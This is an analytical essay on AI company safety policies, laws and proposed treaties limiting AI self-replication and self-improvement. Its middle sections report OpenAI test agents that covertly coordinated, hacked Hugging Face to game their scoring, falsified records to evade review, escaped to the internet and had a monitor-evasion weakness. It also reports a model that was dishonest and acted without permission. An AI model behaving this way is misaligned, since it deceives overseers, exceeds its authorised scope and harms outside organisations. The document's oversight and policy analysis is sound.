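Anthropic's limits, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, date from September 2023 and reached their eighth version in May 2026. The company originally promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated that promise.

In the first version, autonomous replication was one of the abilities that required stronger safeguards. In version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic reduced it to a checkpoint. A model that could do software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours would face more tests, but would no longer automatically need stronger safeguards. Anthropic regarded such autonomy as an early sign of more dangerous abilities, and kept its firm requirements for those, including the ability to automate AI research.

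From March 2025, Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model would cross the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. It said that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy.

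Version 3.0 sets the threshold at AI doubling the rate of progress, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace would take one. After readers asked what had to double, Anthropic explained in version 3.1 that it meant progress in AI capabilities as a whole, not the productivity of its researchers. Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which would put the company well past a threshold based on productivity, but the company's published measurements show no sustained doubling of overall progress. Overall progress is the better guide to an intelligence explosion, but it is harder to measure because nobody knows how fast the field would have moved without AI.

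In November 2026 Anthropic activated part of the policy shortly before its initial public offering, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

Version 3.0 also weakened the promise to pause. Earlier versions required Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever its rivals did. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and regular reports that estimate the risk from its models.

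Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It also doubted that any company could meet the strictest security requirements without government help. The argument about competition is plausible, but it was just as plausible in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise without that condition. Outsiders will also find the condition hard to check, because they may never have seen the rivals' best models. In version 3.1 Anthropic added that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it, though any company is free to do that.

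### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical after taking safeguards into account. The company could release a model only if the grade was medium or lower, and could go on developing it only if the grade was high or lower.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the four grades with two thresholds, High and Critical. The new rules bar OpenAI from releasing a model that reaches High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model that reaches Critical, they also require such safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends which safeguards are enough, management decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

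The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that the risks have changed and say publicly what it is doing. Fortune (2025) reported that the changes divided safety experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing the update at all.

The same revision removed self-replication from the graded risks. In 2023 it had been part of one of them, "model autonomy". OpenAI now sets thresholds for AI self-improvement but not for autonomous replication, which it studies as a "research category". It explained that the research categories did not yet meet its criteria, which include that a danger be plausible and measurable. That reason is weaker now that Palisade Research has measured replication along a chain of servers. However, OpenAI does have thresholds for hacking, and a model that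 spreads without permission would usually need to hack.

OpenAI counts a model as Critical in self-improvement if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (for example, four weeks) and the pace lasts for several months. At four weeks per generation, the company might be three generations past the start of the acceleration by the time it had three months of evidence.

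The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls this threshold too permissive, because Anthropic's requires only a doubling. It also objects that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement, and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the company's report on GPT-5.5 without outside evaluators. It proposes that OpenAI stop once an independent body judges that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two months. This limit would be easier to check, but evaluators would need a large set of tasks that long.

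So far, OpenAI has not treated Critical as a reason to withhold a model from everyone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, rated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first Critical model in cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it two days later with stronger safeguards. In November it released a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Such releases help defenders, and OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser.

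OpenAI is now rewriting the framework because its models are approaching or crossing the thresholds, many of which date from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. It is reasonable to revise old rules in light of experience, but a company that does so just as the rules begin to constrain it has an obvious temptation to loosen them.

### The attack

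Developers use Hugging Face to share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 the company disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Some of the test tasks were unintentionally impossible.

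Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

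Agents with impossible tasks were trying to get a passing score on a test by cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, while OpenAI says they were looking for the solutions. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway.

The attack did not involve self-replication, because OpenAI had started all the agents itself and the attack grew when agents that were already running found the messages and joined. It did not involve self-improvement either, because the agents did not build a better model. But OpenAI was late to notice what its own systems were doing, and a company has to notice that to contain either threat.

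### Missed warnings

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives this sequence of events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage; OpenAI takes the affected service offline and makes repairs |
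| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and begins to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |

The monitoring tools raised alerts before the attack, but people did not understand what they meant. The leaders of incident detection and response did not know in early July that the agents had a message board, though another team had seen one in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

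On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The connection between OpenAI's agents and the attack emerged three days later, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack.

OpenAI began to contain the agents nine days after the break-in started. At the speeds implied by Palisade's experiments, a population of copies could have doubled 18 to 27 times in that time, unless it ran out of suitable machines first.

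Shutting the models down also took time. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work with the prototype's family of models, but found another version still running on 29 July. These models were in the company's own research systems, where it had full authority to switch them off, and copies on other people's computers would have been much harder to find.

METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the agent records it evaluated. The agents were trying to hide their cheating because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would read those records. A company that relies on an agent's own record of its actions could therefore miss misbehaviour that the agent has hidden.

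OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which excluded the company's own investigation and its planned repairs, so METR's findings don't confirm OpenAI's account of its response. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, but METR says the report discloses any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. It admits that it kept in mind the danger of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its findings.

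The Preparedness Framework offered little protection because it requires safeguards during development only for Critical models. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and the other model was a prototype. The attack also came from the kind of test used to determine whether a model has reached a threshold. Such tests require a company to let the model attempt dangerous tasks, so it needs strong containment before it knows how dangerous the model is.

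### The pauses

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July. On 18 August it announced a wider slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI was also keeping its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

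The safeguards caused significant costs and delays to research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and the new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes.

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models, as well as tests and other work in which those models used tools. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI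 resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

This response was much faster than the one in July. OpenAI also replayed the July records through the new system, which raised an alert about half an hour after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI ran it after studying the attack. The September result is better evidence because nobody knew in advance what the model would do.

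Outsiders still found weaknesses. In October METR and Redwood Research reported one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its product safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

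In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. That seems fair, since customers would not want such a model. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI would hold back a profitable one.

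Anthropic had similar problems. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In a 31 August post, it said it had halted outside partners' hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, while other training continued.

At the end of November Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, while the company improves the security of its weights and moves dozens of employees to safety work. Amodei called the delay a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic's shares were up 8 per cent, which suggests that investors did not see a short delay as a serious threat to its business.

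By mid-November OpenAI required a safety case (a structured argument that a model will behave safely) during training and no longer connected its frontier training systems to the live internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

### Inquiries and the White House Accord

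In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI's role in the attack. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the attack did not prompt it. The Senate and the FTC can both demand documents that a company would not choose to publish, but an inquiry alone does not require a company to change its safeguards.

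On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, as the Associated Press and *Forbes* reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

The accord at least commits rivals to similar arrangements, which should make the burden slightly easier for each to accept. It does not require them to stop at any particular capability. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own policy, but a company can pass that check easily if its policy is weak.

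### The value of company limits

Companies can act much faster than governments. OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and told the public the next day. It could judge this because it had the model, the test results and the people who understood them, while no regulator had all three. The pauses also show that a company will sometimes delay its most valuable work.

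However, the thresholds only partly explain these decisions. The possible Critical rating contributed to the August slowdown, but the September pause followed an escape, and Amodei presented Anthropic's delay as a voluntary precaution. Managers were also reacting to events or using their own judgement, which is better than ignoring danger but means outsiders can't predict what they will do next time.

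Letting companies judge themselves makes this worse, because a company loses out if it finds its own model dangerous. Anthropic's first review of its policy, in October 2024, is a mild example. The company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that this would avoid rushed work. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapses, and its reason for the extension is sensible, but it alone judged both the lapses and the reason.

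Outside assessors could help, and OpenAI named its first group of embedded assessors in November. The Decoder reports that METR also wants companies to log misbehaviour systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst cases. Neither measure stops a company from withdrawing a promise. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, published by thezvi, covers both the change to Anthropic's pause commitment and the company's heavy spending on compute to speed up AI research. That combination is the most worrying, because the company now has more to gain from continuing and has given itself more freedom to do so.

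The pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks, and the companies expected to resume. A limit on self-improvement might have to hold for months or years while a rival caught up, and the company would give up the largest advantage it had ever had. Nothing in 2026 tested whether a company would do that. Companies could still make their promises more reliable by letting an independent body decide when a model has crossed a threshold and giving several months' notice before weakening a rule.

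## Laws on the most capable AI models

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety rules they publish, though the developers write those rules themselves. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union can fine developers or ask them to withdraw a model. Official guidance in China warns of AI that copies itself. None of these laws prohibits companies from letting AI build its own successor.

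### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals mostly with particular uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, but one chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". *Recital 110* gives examples of such risks, including models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". Recitals explain a law's purpose and create no duties, but regulators and courts use them to interpret the rest of the law.

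The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, the developer should notify the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve chips long in advance, so the AI Office could hear of a model before its training ends. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* emphasises testing before the first release.

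The Commission published the details in a Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers may follow the code or show in some other way that they comply with the law. The code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, according to the Commission's description, which Sidley's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

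Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory of the safety chapter must assess. The code defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-replication and self-improvement among the possible sources. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test each model against that limit and report the results to the AI Office. A company must also file a report within two days of learning that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of learning of a serious security breach, such as a model copying out its own weights.

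The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 93*). National regulators enforce most of the Act, but JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that only the Commission enforces this part. It can request documents under *Article 91*, and under *Article 92* it can ask for access to a model's source code and appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. Under *Article 93* it can ask the developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

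These powers are stronger than those of any American state, but they may be slow. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting anything, and Article 93 sets no deadline for acting on a danger. The European Commission has also called its thinking on regulating AI agents preliminary.

### Three American states

California's law, SB 53, applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

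- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A model that escaped by copying itself could fit this definition, but faster AI research would fit only if it also led to one of the listed acts.

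Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover models used only inside the company, including the danger that a model evades the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

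Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that, after another change, companies have to report stolen weights or loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. A July 2025 draft required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law does not require this, although it would be among the first things an emergency official needed to know.

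New York's RAISE Act also lost its strongest provisions. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Willkie, 2025). Developers would also have had to report some cases of a model acting autonomously without a user's request, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendment became law on 27 March 2026 (LegiPlex, 2026).

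New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely copies California's law but is stricter in a few respects, according to the State Senate's text. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a repeated violation can bring a $3 million penalty. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and may consider further reporting requirements. The office could therefore ask companies how much of their AI research is done by AI, without a new law.

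Illinois passed its own version, SB 315, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) records. The law's 72-hour deadline matches New York's, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

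The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor must see unredacted documents, may have no financial interest in the company, and can't be paid according to the result. The company must publish the report with only limited redactions. This partly answers a criticism of California's SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. But the Illinois auditors will mostly check whether a company follows a framework it wrote itself.

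President Trump wants one national AI policy instead of different state laws. He signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, as National Law Review notes. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the New York law as in tension with this policy. In the order, he told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but a president can't repeal them. Congress could override them, though the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

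All three states have prepared for a federal law by letting companies meet the incident-reporting rules through an equivalent federal standard. Illinois accepts such a standard only if it also requires independent audits. The state laws are now so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common state model. This similarity weakens the complaint that companies face a patchwork of conflicting rules.

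### China

China's clearest official statement on these dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025. The first version warned that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. The revision made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is only guidance, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

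The binding rules on generative AI date from 2023 and apply to services for the public. Providers of influential services must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and the authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The rules exempt research and development that doesn't serve the public. Separate network security rules, which took effect in November 2025, require network operators to report serious incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure.

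### A laboratory whose model does the research

Suppose a lab has an unreleased model that does most of the lab's AI research. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but each new model speeds up work on the next.

| Law | Who must notice | Whom the company must tell, and when | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The company | The AI Office, within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, if it intends to release the model in the EU | Probably nobody before release |
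| California | The company | The Office of Emergency Services, about every three months | Nobody |
| New York, from 2027 | The company | The new state office, about every three months | Nobody |
| Illinois, from 2027 | The company, with a yearly audit from 2028 | The state emergency agency, about every three months | Nobody |
| China | Nobody under the AI rules | Nobody under the AI rules | Nobody under the AI rules, though the government has wide general powers |

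In the three states, the company must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk but need not say how much of its research is done by AI. It could honestly report that it thinks the risk is low even if its research had become several times faster. At the pace described in OpenAI's Critical threshold, the company would produce about three generations of models between summaries.

State attorneys general can sue if a company breaks its own framework, so a published promise to pause is partly enforceable. But the penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of the lowest revenue at which the penalties apply. A company could also withdraw the promise instead of pausing, as long as it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. So Anthropic would still have been free to weaken its commitment to pause, as it did in February 2026.

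Employees may know more than is in the official summaries. SB 53 protects employees who tell the attorney general about a serious danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Other employees, such as an engineer who noticed that nobody understood the latest model, might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking.

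The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 112*. A model that the company never planned to sell could therefore stay outside the Act indefinitely. Another recital might bring such a model under the Act, because it exempts internal use only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others. The Commission could argue that a model which designs the company's next product is essential to that product. The company would cite the exclusion for research, which is the clearer text.

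### An open-weight model that spreads

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and tells it to break into computers and copy itself commits a crime almost everywhere, but the laws on AI models put their duties on the developer.

| Law | Who must notice | Whom they must tell, and when | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, if the model poses systemic risk | The AI Office, within two to five days under the code for most serious attacks | The Commission can request withdrawal, but this doesn't remove copies |
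| California | Nobody has a duty to look | The developer tells the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a critical incident | Nobody |
| New York, from 2027 | Nobody has a duty to look | The developer tells the new state office within 72 hours of learning of a critical incident | Nobody |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Nobody has a duty to look | The developer tells the state emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours of learning of a critical incident | Nobody |
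| China | Operators of the affected networks | The cyberspace authorities or police, within one to four hours of a serious incident | The authorities can suspend a public service, but not copies abroad |

Qwen3.6-27B, which installed itself on a chain of servers in Palisade's experiment, is probably too small for the American laws to cover. Training a model takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. At 27 billion parameters, it would take more than 600 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26 calculations and more than 60 trillion to reach the European one. Its developer, Alibaba, used about 36 trillion for an earlier generation. Later stages of training add to the total, but probably not enough to reach the American threshold. The Commission could designate the model anyway, but the three states would have to change their laws or wait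 for larger models.

Even for a larger model, many outbreaks would not count as critical incidents. If copies did $200 million of damage and injured nobody, the developer would probably have nothing to report in any of the three states. The July attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. No one was hurt, and any damage was probably far below $1 billion, but some of OpenAI's agents falsified records, and the definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring. Such deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke deception, and lawyers could argue either way about whether the falsified records meet those conditions.

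The deadlines are also long compared with how fast an AI could copy itself. At the 8 to 12 hours per doubling implied by some of Palisade's results, the number of copies would grow between 64-fold and 512-fold in 72 hours. Fifteen days is long enough for at least 30 doublings, so the copies would run out of suitable machines before California's deadline. Each deadline starts only when the developer learns of the problem, so OpenAI could have met any of them after the Hugging Face attack, even though it took more than a week to discover its own role.

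Network security rules bring faster warnings because they apply to the organisations under attack. The EU requires essential services to give a warning within 24 hours, and China requires critical infrastructure operators to report within one hour, whether or not an AI model carried out the attack. These duties are more useful for stopping an outbreak because the operators, unlike the developer, can disconnect the infected machines.

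### Human oversight

Both cases show how much the laws rely on people inside the company, who have to assess a model and recognise an incident before any report goes to the state. National Law Review finds the same reliance on people in a widely used voluntary framework from NIST, the American standards agency. The framework recommends that people be able to shut a system down.

The article proposes that each company name a senior person responsible for a highly autonomous system, as American brokerage firms do for their trading software. Companies could also require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. This requirement would suit research laboratories, because an inspector can check whether someone approved a model and what evidence they had. But approval would mean little if AI had written the code, reviewed it and drafted the summary the person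 signed. Regulators could require the company to state beforehand which test results would lead that person to refuse approval.

Approval would do nothing about copies that a criminal had released. National Law Review also suggests a broader rule, under which regulators would list conduct that must not occur, such as an AI system escaping its permitted environment or entering other systems without authorisation, and each company would have to show how its controls prevent it. The Hugging Face attack would clearly have broken such a rule, even though nobody died. A developer that published a model's weights could promise much less about preventing such conduct.

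### Governments and their contractors

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The New York and Illinois laws define a developer as a nongovernmental person or group, so a government laboratory has no duties under either.

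These exemptions cover some of the most worrying projects. If a government built a cyber weapon that copies itself, or used a self-improving model in secret military research, none of these laws would require a report. A federal agency might also use a secrecy clause to stop a contractor from telling California about a dangerous model.

Legislators had limited choice about the military exemptions, because an American state can't regulate the federal government's own work and the EU's treaties leave national security to its members. Militaries also have good reasons for secrecy, since a public report on a cyber weapon might reveal the flaws it exploits. The law of armed conflict still applies, but it mainly covers weapons and their use, and each state reviews its own weapons. If a company also sells a military model to the public, it must still meet the ordinary duties for the public version.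 A purely military model needs a separate system of oversight, with inspectors who are cleared to see secret work and have the power to stop it.

### Burdens on the careful

Critics object that these laws burden large developers, who already publish safety policies, and miss reckless people who use other models. The wording of the state laws gives this objection some support. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must report critical incidents, but only larger companies face civil penalties for failing to do so, which gives smaller ones less reason to comply. New York also exempts academic research at its universities.

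California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. Updating the law in these ways would work if danger spread gradually from the largest models to smaller ones, but a limit based on compute will miss some small models that are unusually good at hacking, as Qwen3.6-27B was for its size.

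Dangerous abilities usually appear first in the most capable models. If large companies report them early, governments have a few months to prepare before open-weight models catch up. The laws also add little work for the leading companies, which already write most of the required documents. Large companies are not always careful, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, compared it with the safeguards that governments built for cars, electricity and air travel, according to the Daily Herald. He said governments had neither banned those technologies nor left them alone. Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft after one crash, but Illinois can only fine an AI developer and read its reports. A narrow emergency power would bring the law closer to his comparison by letting the state order a company to suspend a model for a few days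 after a serious escape, with a quick appeal to a court. To also cover small developers, legislators could require anyone who publishes the weights of a model of any size to test first whether it can break into computers and copy itself.

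## Proposals for an international agreement

A national law has little effect on laboratories in other countries, so scientists and campaigners have drafted worldwide rules for AI that copies or improves itself. Some of these proposals are a sentence long, and one is a complete treaty that provides for inspectors. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about the dangers of advanced AI, but neither has agreed to limit its own AI development.

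### Red lines on copying and self-improvement

An early version of the rule is Principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which came out of a conference in California. It covers systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could lead to "rapidly increasing quality or quantity". The principle allows such systems under strict safety and control measures, but does not specify the measures or who should apply them.

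In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI that could copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help. This includes any AI that could create a new system of similar or greater ability.

The IDAIS rule covers what a system can do, even if it never does it. Under a literal reading, some published models already break it. In Palisade's experiment, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself along a chain of servers after a single instruction, and nobody can remove that ability from copies people have downloaded. The statement also doesn't specify whose approval counts, so a criminal's approval might be enough. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of behaviour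 to prohibit, but it doesn't specify who can authorize it either.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security. The campaign endorses no particular red line, which probably made the call easier to sign but left governments the hardest part, choosing the red lines. They had reached no such agreement by early December 2026.

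Two statements from 2026 are more specific. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* opposes designs that allow AI systems to copy themselves or "autonomously self-improve". The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* opposes fully automated self-improvement unless people can monitor and halt it. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* describes the July assembly on AI and nuclear weapons that produced the Rome declaration.

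| Statement | What it would restrict | Whom it addresses | Would ordinary AI-assisted coding break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar Principle 22 | Nothing outright; it asks for strict controls | Nobody in particular | No |
| IDAIS, Beijing | The ability to copy or improve itself without human approval and help | Developers, through national regulators | No, if a person approves the work and takes part in it |
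| Global Call | Whatever governments later agree | Governments | Depends on what they agree |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Designs that allow copying or autonomous improvement | Designers of AI systems | No, but it might forbid an agent that starts extra copies of an online service |
| Rome Declaration | Fully automated self-improvement that people can't monitor and halt | Organisations and governments | No |

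None of these statements would stop programmers from using AI. The difficult cases are between coding assistance and full automation. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August 2026, under human supervision. This satisfies the IDAIS wording as long as the supervision is real, but a manager who approved hundreds of changes without reading them might satisfy it too. The Rome wording would allow a company to automate all its research if it kept a working off switch, but the switch would be little use against an intelligence explosion that the company wanted to continue.

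### A treaty against superintelligence

Other proposals would stop AI development well before full automation. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people have signed the call. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development.

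The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They would halt progress until researchers solve the problem, which could take decades. These are the main clauses:

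- Purpose (Article I): no party develops superintelligence or permits work that materially advances towards it.
- Definitions (Article II): superintelligence is AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build it.
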